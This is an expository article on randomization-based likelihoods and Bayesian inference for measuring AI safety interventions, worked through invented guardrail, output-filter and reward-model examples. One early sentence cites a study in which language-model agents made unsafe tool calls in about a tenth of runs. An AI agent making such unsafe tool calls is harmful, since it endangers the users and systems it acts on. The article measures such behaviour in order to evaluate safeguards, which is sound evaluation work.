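# Randomization-based likelihoods for measuring the effect of AI safety interventions

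## Randomised evaluations, potential outcomes and likelihoods

AI developers often A/B test a safety measure by running the system on a set of tasks, with the measure on for some and off for others, and comparing the results. If they choose at random which tasks get the measure, the test is a randomized experiment, and statisticians have had methods for those since the 1920s. A more recent method, the randomization-based likelihood, uses the known probabilities of the random assignment to calculate how probable the observed result would be for each possible size of the measure's effect, often without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Combining this likelihood with what the evaluator believed about the effect before the test gives a probability distribution for the effect.

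An agent is a language model that can call tools such as a shell or an email client, and a guardrail checks each tool call before it executes. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents built on four models made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of 1,600 runs without a guardrail, with rates between 8.0% and 16.8% depending on the model. In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a developer runs four of eight tasks, chosen at random, with a guardrail and the other four without it, then counts the policy violations in each run.

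| Task | Violations without guardrail | Violations with guardrail | Effect | Arm drawn | Score seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | control | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | guardrail | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | control | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 | guardrail | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | guardrail | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | guardrail | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | control | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | control | 4 |

The unit is whatever the developer assigns at random. Here the units are tasks, and each task gets one run. The two conditions, called arms, are treated (with the guardrail) and control (without it). The second and third columns hold each task's potential outcomes, which are the scores it would get in each arm. Writing a single number in each cell assumes that a task's score does not depend on which arms the other tasks are assigned to, and that there is only one version of the guardrail.

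The developer sees only the last two columns of the table, so half of the potential outcomes are missing. This is why *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2018) treats the subject as a missing-data problem. The developer wants to know the average effect, which is the mean of the fourth column. Here it is −1, meaning that the guardrail prevents one violation per task on average, though it does nothing on half the tasks.

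*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes an evaluation design in which a person sends a prompt, two language models each generate a response, and a random draw determines which response the person reads and rates. The missing potential outcome is the rating the person would have given the other response, which exists but is never shown to them.

The assignment mechanism is the known probability of every possible allocation of units to arms. With complete randomization, the developer fixes the arm sizes in advance, n₁ treated and n₀ control out of N units, and gives every allocation of those sizes the same probability, n₁!n₀!/N!. With four tasks in each arm, that probability is 1/70. If the developer instead tosses a fair coin for each of the eight tasks, there are 2⁸ = 256 allocations, each with probability 1/256. Two of them put all eight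 tasks in the same arm, with no other arm to compare them with.

The coins that assign treatment need not be fair, and their probabilities can differ between units. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (Branson and Bind, 2017) analyses the case in which unit i has its own probability eᵢ of treatment. The probability of an allocation is then a product over units, with a factor eᵢ for each treated unit and 1 − eᵢ for each control unit. A developer who wanted more guardrail data on the riskiest tasks could give those tasks a 0.8 probability of treatment, and the analysis would remain valid as long as it used that probability.

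### Two places to get the uncertainty from

The four guardrail runs average 0.25 violations and the four control runs average 2.25, so the estimated effect is −2. The true effect is −1. To put an error bar on the estimate, the developer has to specify what could have come out differently, and there are two quite different ways to do this.

One source of uncertainty is that the tasks could have been different. On this view, the units are random draws from a superpopulation, a large or infinite collection of tasks, and the error bar describes how much the result would vary from one draw to another. This is the usual view in AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its formulas on questions drawn from "an unseen super-population", and the software library *evalci* (2026) likewise treats an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. In an example from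 *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model that gets half of 164 questions right has a standard error of √(0.25/164), about 4 percentage points.

That assumption is harder to accept, because somebody wrote or collected the benchmark's tasks, usually without drawing them at random from a larger population. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, make the same point with data on all 50 American states. When every state is in the data, the difference in average outcomes between two groups of states is known exactly, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers report a positive standard error anyway, and so assume, often without noticing, that the states were drawn from an imaginary population.

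The other answer is that the assignment could have been different. Task 4 might have been assigned to the control arm and scored 4 instead of 1. Design-based, or randomization-based, inference treats the potential outcomes as fixed and the assignment mechanism as the only source of randomness. Abadie and colleagues point out that this uncertainty remains even when the data include every unit of interest, because half the potential outcomes are still missing.

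The analyst now has to assume that the assignment followed its stated probabilities, which the developer can arrange and an auditor can check, and that the no-interference condition holds. She also has to treat each potential outcome as a fixed number, which is awkward when the model samples its answers. The result is also narrower, since it concerns only the average effect on these eight tasks. Applying it to next month's users requires a further argument about how the tasks relate to what users do. I would still start with this approach for most guardrail tests, since the developer controls the random assignment but not where tasks come from.

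### Fisher's test of no effect anywhere

R. A. Fisher worked out the first test of this kind in the 1930s with eight cups of tea. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of that argument, describes a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets four cups of each kind in random order and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone with no such ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. Getting three of each kind right is much weaker evidence, because 17 of the 70 choices do at least that well.

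The guardrail test has the same 70 allocations. The hypothesis under test is the sharp null, that the guardrail changes no task's score. This claim is strong enough to fill in every missing cell of the table. For example, task 4 would have scored 1 in either arm. The eight observed scores (3, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 4) then stay the same under every allocation, so the analyst can recompute the difference in means for all 70. These values and their probabilities form the statistic's randomization distribution.

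The difference is −2 or lower only when the guardrail group's scores sum to 1 or less. One allocation gives a sum of 0 and four give a sum of 1, so the one-sided p-value is 5/70, about 0.07. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles it to 0.14. With 200 tasks split evenly, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ allocations, so the analyst draws a few thousand at random from the assignment mechanism instead of listing them all.

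None of this requires the tasks to be alike. Fisher imagined that the strength of the tea, its temperature and every other disturbance were fixed for each cup before the random assignment. However much the cups differ, each set of four still has exactly a 1 in 70 chance of being the milk-first set. Similarly, task 8 can be far more dangerous than task 7 without invalidating the p-value.

The test has already been used in language-model research, in a study that did not concern a safety measure. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) asked whether two models write more similar programs from the same verbal theory when it is presented as explicit instructions rather than connected prose. Panossian assigned the formats using sixteen fair bits from a public randomness beacon, one for each block of two slots, and the exact test covered all 2¹⁶ = 65,536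 possible assignments. The smallest p-value among the ten first-stage tests was 0.0593. One measure changed in the second stage, but the results of both stages fell well short of the preregistered criterion for support.

A small p-value is evidence that the guardrail changed something on at least one task, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. To get a range of effect sizes, Branson and Bind repeat the test for other sharp hypotheses, each stating that treatment adds the same amount τ to every unit's score, and keep the values of τ that the test does not reject.

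### Neyman's average and its awkward last term

Jerzy Neyman had tried to estimate the average effect directly in a 1923 Polish paper about crop varieties. The English translation, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), describes an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot of land, marked with the yield that variety would give there. When a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the same plot's balls disappear from the others. Neyman used this scheme to correct what he called a misunderstanding among agricultural researchers, who thought probability theory applied only if yields followed the Gaussian law (the bell curve).

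His estimator is the difference in means. Averaged over all allocations it equals the true average effect, so the −2 in the example is an unlucky draw from a procedure centred on −1. In modern notation its variance under complete randomization is

S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sτ²/N.

S₁² is the variance, across all N units, of the scores they would get with the guardrail, and S₀² is the same for the scores without it. Sτ² is the variance of the individual effects, so it measures how unevenly the guardrail works. All three use the divisor N − 1. In the full table, S₁² = 2, S₀² = 2.57 and Sτ² = 1.43, so the variance of the estimated average effect is 0.5 + 0.64 − 0.18 = 0.96, and its standard deviation is about 0.98 violations.

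The analyst can estimate the first two terms from the spread of scores within each arm. The third depends on how the two potential scores for each task are correlated, and the analyst observes only one of them. Splawa-Neyman expressed this using the correlation r between the two potential yields of a plot. He advised taking r = 1 because r could not be estimated, and accepted that the resulting standard deviation might be too large. Modern practice usually drops the third term. Since Sτ² cannot be negative, the shortened formula never understates the uncertainty, and it is exact when the effect is the same for every unit. In the example it gives 1.14 instead of 0.96.

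The shortened formula has the same form as the variance for independent draws from a superpopulation, and *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) explains that the finite-population and superpopulation approaches give the same variance estimate from the same data. An evaluator who only wants a standard error can therefore often ignore the difference between them. The difference matters for a likelihood, which is calculated from the probability of the data, because the two approaches treat different things as random.

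The variance estimate is also conservative only on average. The developer's eight observed scores give an estimated variance of 0.79, below the true 0.96, because three of the four guardrail runs happened to score 0. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from about −3.7 to −0.3 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.025, compared with 0.14 from Fisher's test.

That looks like a contradiction, since no effect on any task implies no average effect. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) showed that such disagreements also occur in larger samples. In one simulation with 70 treated and 30 control units, Neyman's test rejected and Fisher's did not in 62 of 1,000 randomizations. The two procedures estimate the variance differently, and this difference can persist in larger samples when the treatment has an effect. With only four runs per arm, though, the normal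 approximation is probably the main cause. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (Huch, Feinberg and Dempsey, 2025) found that, in simulations with five units per arm, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true effect only 88.2% of the time.

### Why an evaluator might want a posterior

A p-value of 0.07 is hard to use when deciding whether to ship the guardrail. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guardrail does nothing. The person deciding would rather know the probability that the guardrail prevents, say, at least half a violation per task, and weigh that against the legitimate work it blocks.

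Bayesian inference gives probabilities of that kind. It starts from a prior, a distribution over possible values of the effect θ that expresses what the evaluator believed before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each value of θ, read as a function of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of θ after the test:

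posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ).

The prior can include evidence from an earlier version of the guardrail or from a similar agent. It matters most when runs are expensive and few, but a badly chosen prior also distorts the estimates most in that case. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (Li, Ding and Mealli, 2022) lists this use of prior knowledge among the main advantages of the Bayesian approach, along with uncertainty estimates that follow automatically from the model.

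The likelihood is harder to obtain. Analysts usually assume a distribution for the outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), for instance, models each graded answer as a categorical outcome and derives a posterior for the model's underlying success probabilities. For violation counts, an analyst might choose a Poisson distribution, which forces the variance to equal the mean. Agents that usually commit few violations but occasionally commit many would break that assumption, and eight runs are far too few to reveal it.

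The only distribution the developer knows for certain, that of the random allocation, does not affect the inference about θ. The allocation drawn had probability 1/70 whatever the guardrail's effect, so this probability multiplies the likelihood by the same constant at every θ and cancels. Li and colleagues show more generally that the assignment mechanism drops out of the posterior for the population average effect when assignment does not depend on the missing outcomes and the priors for the assignment and outcome models are independent.

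Fisher's count suggests recovering it by holding the scores fixed and using the probability of the difference in means instead of the probability of the allocation. If the guardrail has no effect, exactly 4 of the 70 allocations give a difference of −2, so the likelihood at θ = 0 is 4/70. If the guardrail removes exactly one violation from every task, filling in the missing scores by that rule and counting again gives a likelihood of 8/70, twice the support for no effect.

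Huch and colleagues base their method, Bayesian randomization inference, on likelihoods of this sort, which can be flat and uninformative for continuous scores. But while the sharp null determines the missing scores for the first count, the second count required choosing the "one fewer" rule. That rule is a poor choice here because it gives task 7, which had no violations without the guardrail, a score of minus one with it. So although the 70 comes from the developer's random draw, the 8 comes partly from a guess about runs that never happened. Can the assignment mechanism supply a whole likelihood without such a guess?

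## Yes-or-no outcomes: a likelihood from random assignment alone

When each outcome is either pass or fail, random assignment alone is enough to define a likelihood. J. B. Copas derived this likelihood in 1973, and Ding and Miratrix (2017), in *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data*, used it for Bayesian inference without assuming any distribution for the outcomes. The evaluator still has to judge whether the intervention could make some outcomes worse, because the experiment provides very little evidence about that.

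Suppose a developer tests an output filter, a program that checks a model's answers and replaces any that look dangerous with a refusal. The developer has 20 tasks and picks ten at random to run with the filter. Eight of the ten filtered tasks end safely, compared with four of the ten unfiltered ones, so the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

### Four kinds of task in an urn

With only two possible outcomes, a task can have only four pairs of potential outcomes.

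| Kind of task | With the filter | Without the filter | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe anyway | safe | safe | N₁₁ |
| Helped | safe | unsafe | N₁₀ |
| Harmed | unsafe | safe | N₀₁ |
| Unsafe anyway | unsafe | unsafe | N₀₀ |

The average effect is (N₁₀ − N₀₁)/N, the share of tasks the filter helps minus the share it harms.

Ding and Miratrix picture the units as balls in an urn, with one colour for each kind. Complete randomization draws n₁ balls without replacement for the treated arm, and the rest form the control arm. The developer doesn't know how many balls there are of each colour, but for any proposed set of four counts, the probability of the observed result is the share of possible draws that would produce it.

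The four counts describe all the potential outcomes, though not which task has which, so the analyst doesn't need a rule like "one fewer violation" to fill in the missing scores. But this approach has more unknowns. Twenty tasks can be divided among the four kinds in 1,771 ways, and each way is a separate hypothesis, which I will call a table.

### The likelihood when the filter does no harm

Ding and Miratrix start with monotonicity, the assumption that the intervention makes no unit's outcome worse. In the example, this means N₀₁ = 0, which leaves 231 tables. The assumption is reasonable for a filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal, but less so for an agent that might try something riskier after a blocked action, or for a model that samples a fresh answer in every run.

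Monotonicity lets us classify six of the 20 tasks. The four unfiltered tasks that ended safely must be safe anyway, because a helped task would have been unsafe without the filter. Likewise, the two filtered tasks that ended unsafely must be unsafe anyway. The other 14 are ambiguous, since each could be a helped task.

Now suppose that eight tasks are safe anyway, eight are helped and four are unsafe anyway. Four of the safe-anyway tasks are in the control arm, so the other four must be in the filtered arm. The remaining four safe results in the filtered arm must then be helped tasks, and the two unsafe results must be two of the four unsafe-anyway tasks. The number of draws that do this is

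C(8, 4) × C(8, 4) × C(4, 2) = 70 × 70 × 6 = 29,400,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 possible draws, so the likelihood of this table is 0.159.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. If a filtered tasks end safely and b unsafely, and c unfiltered tasks end safely, the likelihood is

C(N₁₁, c) × C(N₁₀, a + c − N₁₁) × C(N₀₀, b) / C(N, n₁).

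The likelihood is zero for any table that could not have produced the data. In the example, N₁₁ must lie between 4 and 12 and N₀₀ between 2 and 8, which leaves 9 × 7 = 63 feasible tables. The table with eight tasks safe anyway and eight helped has the highest likelihood. If the filter has no effect, 12 tasks are safe anyway and eight are unsafe anyway, and the likelihood is 495 × 28 / 184,756 = 0.075.

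To get a posterior, the developer needs a prior over the tables. Ding and Miratrix suggest a uniform one, which here gives each of the 231 tables the same weight. The posterior mean of the average effect is then 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.60. The mean is below the raw difference of 0.40 because a uniform prior over tables is not uniform over effects. Under this prior, the filter helps a third of the tasks on average, which pulls the estimate down slightly.

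This posterior has the advantage of excluding impossible values. At most 14 of the 20 tasks can be helped tasks, so the effect cannot exceed 0.70. Ding and Miratrix also give a normal approximation, with a variance formula that uses monotonicity. In the example, its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.74, so it includes values that the data rule out.

### Why the posterior gives 0.02 and Fisher's test gives 0.085

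The posterior probability that the filter has no effect is 0.02. Fisher's one-sided p-value for the same data is 0.085, which sounds much less conclusive. Both calculations use 0.075, the probability of exactly this result if the filter does nothing. Fisher's test adds 0.010 for the more extreme results, in which nine or ten filtered tasks end safely. To get the posterior, we compare 0.075 with the likelihoods of the other 62 feasible tables.

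Most of the gap comes from the prior. The filter has no effect in 21 of the 231 tables, one for each possible number of safe tasks, so the developer starts with a probability of 0.09 for no effect. The data then rule out 20 of these 21, because if the filter does nothing, the number of safe tasks must be the 12 observed. They leave 62 of the 210 tables in which the filter has an effect.

The surviving no-effect table fits the data better than most of the 62 others, with a likelihood of 0.075 compared with their average of 0.058. The probability of no effect still falls from 0.09 to 0.02, because the prior spread its weight over 20 no-effect tables that turned out to be impossible. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule, but a developer who reads 0.02 as the experiment's conclusion would be misled.

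A more sceptical developer might put a prior probability of one half on the filter affecting no task, spread evenly over the 21 tables where that is true, and spread the other half evenly over the remaining tables. The next table shows how the probability that the filter affects no task changes under each prior, with and without monotonicity.

| Prior | Harm ruled out | Harm allowed |
|---|---|---|
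| Equal weight on every table | 0.09 → 0.020 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Half the weight on no effect | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

All four cells use the same experiment. Assuming monotonicity lowers the sceptic's answer from 0.24 to 0.17. Switching from the sceptic's prior to the uniform one, while still assuming monotonicity, lowers it from 0.17 to 0.02. Fisher's p-value is 0.085 in all four cells because it depends on neither a prior nor monotonicity.

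I think a developer who reports a posterior from so few runs should report the prior probability of no effect next to it. Otherwise readers cannot tell how much of the posterior came from the 20 tasks.

### Allowing the filter to do harm

Without monotonicity, every group in the data is a mixture. A filtered task that ended safely may be helped or safe anyway, and an unfiltered task that ended safely may be harmed or safe anyway. The four counts no longer determine how many tasks of each kind landed in each arm, so the likelihood becomes a sum over the possibilities. If x is the number of safe-anyway tasks in the filtered arm, it is the sum over all feasible x of

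C(N₁₁, x) × C(N₁₀, a − x) × C(N₀₁, N₁₁ + N₀₁ − c − x) × C(N₀₀, b + c + x − N₁₁ − N₀₁) / C(N, n₁).

Ding and Miratrix treat N₀₁ as a sensitivity parameter rather than estimating it, because the data cannot identify it and a prior on it might therefore drive the results. The analyst fixes N₀₁ at several values to see how much the conclusions change.

They also suggest a range of values to try for N₀₁. If tasks that are safe without the filter are at least as likely as the others to be safe with it, and the filter does not do harm on average, then N₀₁ is at most N × p₀ × (1 − p₁). Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of tasks that would be safe with and without the filter. At the observed rates this limit is 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the developer would try 0 and 1. Without the first assumption, the observed rates allow up to four harmed tasks.

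| Harmed tasks, N₀₁ | Posterior mean effect | 95% interval | Probability that the average effect is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.023 |

The conclusion about the average effect hardly depends on what we assume about N₀₁. A uniform prior over all 1,771 tables, with N₀₁ left free, also gives a probability of 0.024 that the average effect is zero or negative. In this example, a developer who only wants to know whether the filter helps on balance therefore doesn't need to worry much about monotonicity.

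The last row has a narrower interval than the first because the last term of Neyman's variance formula, which is subtracted, grows with the number of harmed units when the average effect stays the same. Ding and Miratrix found the same pattern when they reanalysed data on people who fell, jumped or were pushed onto the tracks in the London Underground. At stations with a drainage pit below the track, 18 of 32 people survived, compared with 5 of 21 at stations without one. Treating this as a randomized experiment for illustration, they got a 95% interval for the pit's effect on survival of 0.075 to 0.509 if it harmed nobody, and 0.094 to 0.472 if it harmed five people.

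The developer can also avoid N₀₁ by estimating only the filter's net effect on the ten filtered tasks, which is the number it made safe minus the number it made unsafe. Ding and Miratrix show that this net number equals the total number of safe results, here 12, minus the number of the 20 tasks that would have been safe without the filter. The control arm is a random sample of the 20 tasks, so it gives direct evidence about that second number, whether or not monotonicity holds. In the example, the exact 95% interval for the net number runs from −1 to 8. The interval is valid but not very informative, since there were only ten control runs.

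### Can the experiment count the harmed tasks?

The average effect doesn't show how many tasks a filter makes unsafe. A filter that makes 12 tasks safe and four unsafe has the same average effect as one that makes eight safe and none unsafe, but a developer might refuse to ship the first. In each of the following five tables, 16 of the 20 tasks are safe with the filter and eight are safe without it, which exactly matches the observed rates.

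| Harmed | Helped | Safe anyway | Unsafe anyway | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.180 |

The likelihood is nearly flat, and statisticians disagree about how to interpret the small variation that remains. Christy and Kowalski (2026) argue in *Counting Defiers* that it is usable evidence about harm. "Defiers" is the economists' name for units whose outcome moves against the intervention. In their main example, three of six smokers are offered a payment if they quit. Two of those three quit, as does one of the other three. Three tables match these rates, and in them the payment would stop zero, one and two smokers from quitting. The observed result occurs in 8, 6 and 12 of the 20 possible assignments respectively, so the likelihoods are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60. On this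 evidence, their best estimate is that the payment would make four smokers quit and stop the other two from quitting.

When the same procedure is applied to the filter, the table with the highest likelihood of all 1,771, at 0.244, has 14 helped tasks, six harmed tasks and no others. Among tables with no harmed tasks, the highest likelihood is 0.159. Taken at face value, this means that the filter changed the outcome of every task and made nearly a third of them worse.

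I don't think a developer should take the table with 14 helped and six harmed tasks at face value. Christy and Kowalski explain that the likelihood tends to be higher when the units belong to fewer kinds and each kind splits evenly between the arms, simply because more assignments then produce the data. This table has only two kinds, which raises its likelihood. The 20 results don't identify any task that the filter made worse.

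Copas had already noticed the problem. Loh (2016) recounts in *Finite Population Inference for Causal Parameters* that Copas showed the two observed success rates approximately follow a joint normal distribution in large experiments. The share of units affected in either direction changes only the correlation between the two rates, and the likelihood peaks at the smallest or largest share that the observed rates allow. Ding and Miratrix call this behaviour pathological and attribute it to the lack of identification.

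*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) shows that this diagnosis is not quite right. A parameter is identified, in the textbook sense, if different values of it give different distributions of the data, and the four counts meet this definition. Take the case of two tasks, one in each arm. If one is safe anyway and the other unsafe anyway, the developer will always see exactly one safe result. If one is helped and the other harmed, the developer will see either two safe results or none. Repeating the random assignment on the same two tasks would soon distinguish these cases.

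But the developer assigns the tasks only once. Chen and colleagues point out that in a large experiment, learning about harm amounts to estimating the correlation between two numbers from a single pair. Adding tasks makes each rate more precise but still provides only one pair.

They also prove that as the experiment grows, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the largest amount of harm that the success rates allow if the two arms' rates are on opposite sides of one half. If both rates are on the same side, it approaches zero. With thousands of tasks and true rates of 80% and 40%, the developer would almost certainly estimate that the filter harms about 20% of tasks, even if it harms none.

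Christy and Kowalski's application shows how abrupt this can be. In a trial of payments to pregnant smokers, 69 of 306 paid women quit, compared with 26 of 306 in the control group, and the estimate is that the payment stopped nobody from quitting. They then consider a hypothetical version with the same average effect, in which 154 of the paid women (just over half) and 111 of the control group quit. Now the estimate is that the payment stopped 36% of the women from quitting.

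Formal tests do little better. *Counting Defiers* (Kowalski, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug trial with 100 patients in which the estimated average effect was 40 lives saved. The likelihood-based test nevertheless implied, with 95% confidence, that the drug would kill at least three of the patients. Such a test can have the correct false-alarm rate and still have little power to detect harm. For 30 units split evenly, Chen and colleagues calculated the best possible 5% test against each of the 4,495 tables that contain both helped and harmed units. The highest power, or chance of detecting the violation, was 31%. The test that achieved it was designed for the table with 18 units affected in one direction and 12 in the other, and it never detected a table with 17 and 13.

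They also give an upper bound on the power of any test, averaged over tables similar to the one it targets. For a filter that harms four of 20 tasks and helps at least as many, the bound is 5.1% for a test at the 5% level. A developer who ignored the results and raised the alarm at random one time in 20 would do almost as well.

The Bayesian side of the argument is more evenly balanced. Chen and colleagues define monotonicity to mean that the sample does not contain both helped and harmed units, and they construct priors under which no possible result changes its probability. Christy and Kowalski reply that these priors are very strange. For six patients, the priors put all their weight on seven of the 84 possible tables and assign zero probability to the result in the smoking example. Christy and Kowalski also prove that such priors are rare, with measure zero among all priors.

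That reply shows that almost every prior will move, but the move may be small. With a uniform prior over all 1,771 tables, the probability that the filter harms at least one task falls from 0.87 to 0.82. This is a slight shift towards no harm, whereas the maximum likelihood estimate from the same data has six harmed tasks.

Christy and Kowalski are right that the likelihood is not flat, but they describe the evidence as weak. Their 95% credible set for the smoking trial allows for anywhere from 0 to 71 women whom the payment stopped from quitting. They also accept that the evidence disappears if the units are independent draws from a large population. To decide whether a filter is safe to ship, I would therefore follow Ding and Miratrix and vary N₀₁ by hand.

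### Scores with more than two levels

Many safety evaluations grade outcomes on a scale, such as refused, partly complied and fully complied. *Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects for an Ordinal Outcome in Randomized Trials* (Chiba, 2018) extends the urn to ordered scores. With J levels, there are J² kinds of unit instead of four. The effect is the share of units that would score higher with the treatment minus the share that would score lower, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how far apart the levels are.

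Chiba puts a prior on all the tables instead of fixing the number harmed. In a trial of a preventive antibiotic for 79 stroke patients, a uniform prior gave a 95% interval for the change in infection risk of −0.291 to 0.000. An exact confidence interval was wider, from −0.342 to 0.025. The same posterior gives an estimate of about seven patients who would have been infected only if they had received the antibiotic. That number probably depends more on the uniform prior than on the trial, because such data contain little information about harm.

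The number of feasible tables also grows quickly with the number of outcome levels. The stroke trial had 23,798 tables, and the calculation took less than a second. A trial with only 44 patients but three outcome levels had 104 million, and the calculation took 100 minutes. A five-point harm scale would have 25 kinds of unit, so listing every table would soon become impractical even for a small evaluation.

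## Continuous scores: why the likelihood goes flat and how a statistic restores it

When a score can take any value, there are infinitely many possible pairs of potential outcomes, so the analyst cannot list the tables and count. Analysts usually assume a constant-effect model, in which the intervention adds the same amount θ to every unit's score. This leaves a single number to estimate, but the random assignment still provides no information about it until the analyst reduces the data to a summary, such as the difference in means. Even then, the analyst usually has to blur the summary a little.

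### Every effect fits the full data equally well

Huch and colleagues illustrate their notation with four units that score 1.2, 4.9, 3.4 and 3.6, where the second and third are treated. For an invented AI example, suppose the units are prompts and a developer picks two of the four at random to run with an extra safety instruction. A reward model, which is a network trained to rate answers, scores each answer on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and higher scores mean safer answers. The treated prompts average 4.15 and the control prompts 2.4, so the difference in means is 1.75.

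For any value of θ, subtracting θ from the treated scores gives the scores that the prompts would get without the instruction.

| Prompt | Arm | Score seen | Without the instruction, if θ = 0 | If θ = 1.75 | If θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | control | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | treated | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.15 | −1.1 |
| 3 | treated | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.65 | −2.6 |
| 4 | control | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

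All three values of θ fit the data exactly. If the instruction adds 6 points, prompts 2 and 3 would have scored −1.1 and −2.6 without it, and adding 6 gives the observed 4.9 and 3.4. The developer sees these data whenever the draw picks prompts 2 and 3, which has probability 1/6 for every θ, so the likelihood is flat.

*Randomization-based, Bayesian inference of causal effects* (Leavitt, 2023) makes this argument for any number of units and for effects that differ between units. Given any list of individual effects, we can subtract each treated unit's effect from its score. If the list is correct, the adjusted scores would have been the same under every assignment. Every list therefore fits whatever the developer observed, so all lists have the same likelihood.

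An effect of 6 still looks wrong because it would mean that the draw picked the two prompts with the lowest scores, and that the instruction then lifted them to about the level of the others. The draw had a 1/6 chance of picking that pair, the same as for any other pair. Picking the two lowest is suspicious only because it is lopsided, and the analyst needs a statistic to define what counts as lopsided. A conventional Bayesian would instead assume a distribution for the scores, and might find it improbable that two of them are so far below the other two.

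Survey statisticians met the same problem. Godambe showed in 1966 that when the data record which person gave which answer, every possible set of answers from the people outside the sample has the same likelihood (described in Rao, 2011, *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*). One remedy is a prior that treats everyone in the population as interchangeable, which makes the sampled answers informative about the rest. The inference then no longer depends on how the survey drew its sample.

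In 1968, Hartley and Rao proposed another remedy, dropping the labels and keeping only the number of people who gave each answer. The sampling probabilities then matter again. The urn likelihood for pass-or-fail outcomes does much the same, since it uses only the number of safe results in each arm. But dropping the labels doesn't help with the four prompts. Their scores all differ, so for almost every θ only one of the six possible draws puts a 4.9 and a 3.4 in the treated arm.

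### Building a likelihood from the difference in means

Bayesian randomization inference (BRI), the method of Huch and colleagues, reduces the data further. The analyst treats the observed scores as fixed, much as a regression treats its predictors, and chooses a treatment effect model, here the constant-effect model, and a statistic, here the difference in means. For each candidate θ, the analyst uses the model to fill in the missing scores, then calculates the statistic for every possible assignment.

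For example, if θ = 6 and prompts 1 and 2 are treated, the treated scores would be 7.2 and 4.9 and the control scores would be −2.6 and 3.6. The difference in means would be 6.05 − 0.5 = 5.55. The same calculation for all six draws gives the following differences.

| Prompts treated | Difference for any θ | θ = 0 | θ = 1.75 | θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (the actual draw) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
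| 1 and 4 | 2θ − 1.75 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 10.25 |
| 1 and 2 | θ − 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.30 | 5.55 |
| 3 and 4 | θ + 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 6.45 |
| 1 and 3 | θ − 1.95 | −1.95 | −0.20 | 4.05 |
| 2 and 4 | θ + 1.95 | 1.95 | 3.70 | 7.95 |

Each of the last three columns is the randomization distribution that Fisher's test would use for that θ. The likelihood of θ is the share of draws that give the observed difference, 1.75.

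That share is almost always 1/6. The actual draw matches at every θ because it needs no filling in. Another draw matches only when θ is exactly −0.2, 1.3, 1.75, 2.2 or 3.7, which raises the likelihood to 2/6. A prior with a smooth density assigns zero probability to five isolated points, so the posterior would equal the prior. Huch and colleagues describe the same problem for assignment by n fair coin tosses, where the likelihood is 1/2ⁿ for almost every θ. The violation counts in the eight-task example did not have this problem because whole numbers produce many ties.

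The simplest fix is to count near matches. If any difference within 0.5 of 1.75 counts as a match, two of the six draws match at θ = 0, four at θ = 1.75 and one at θ = 6. The likelihoods are 2/6, 4/6 and 1/6, so an effect of 1.75 now has the highest likelihood of the three.

The last step is to multiply this likelihood by the prior and rescale. If a developer thought the only possible effects were 0, 1.75 and 6, all equally likely, their posterior probabilities would be 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. With a prior spread evenly from −5 to 5, the probability that the instruction improves scores rises from 0.50 to 0.61. The change is small because four prompts provide very little evidence.

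Spreading the prior evenly from −50 to 50 instead, perhaps to be neutral, reduces the 0.61 to 0.51. The coarsened likelihood never falls below 1/6, because the actual draw always matches, so even absurdly large effects keep some support, and a wide prior includes many of them. A flat prior over an unlimited range would give no valid posterior. This minimum likelihood shrinks quickly in larger experiments and is already 1/252 with five units in each arm. For a very small test, though, the developer should choose a prior that rules out effects nobody believes in.

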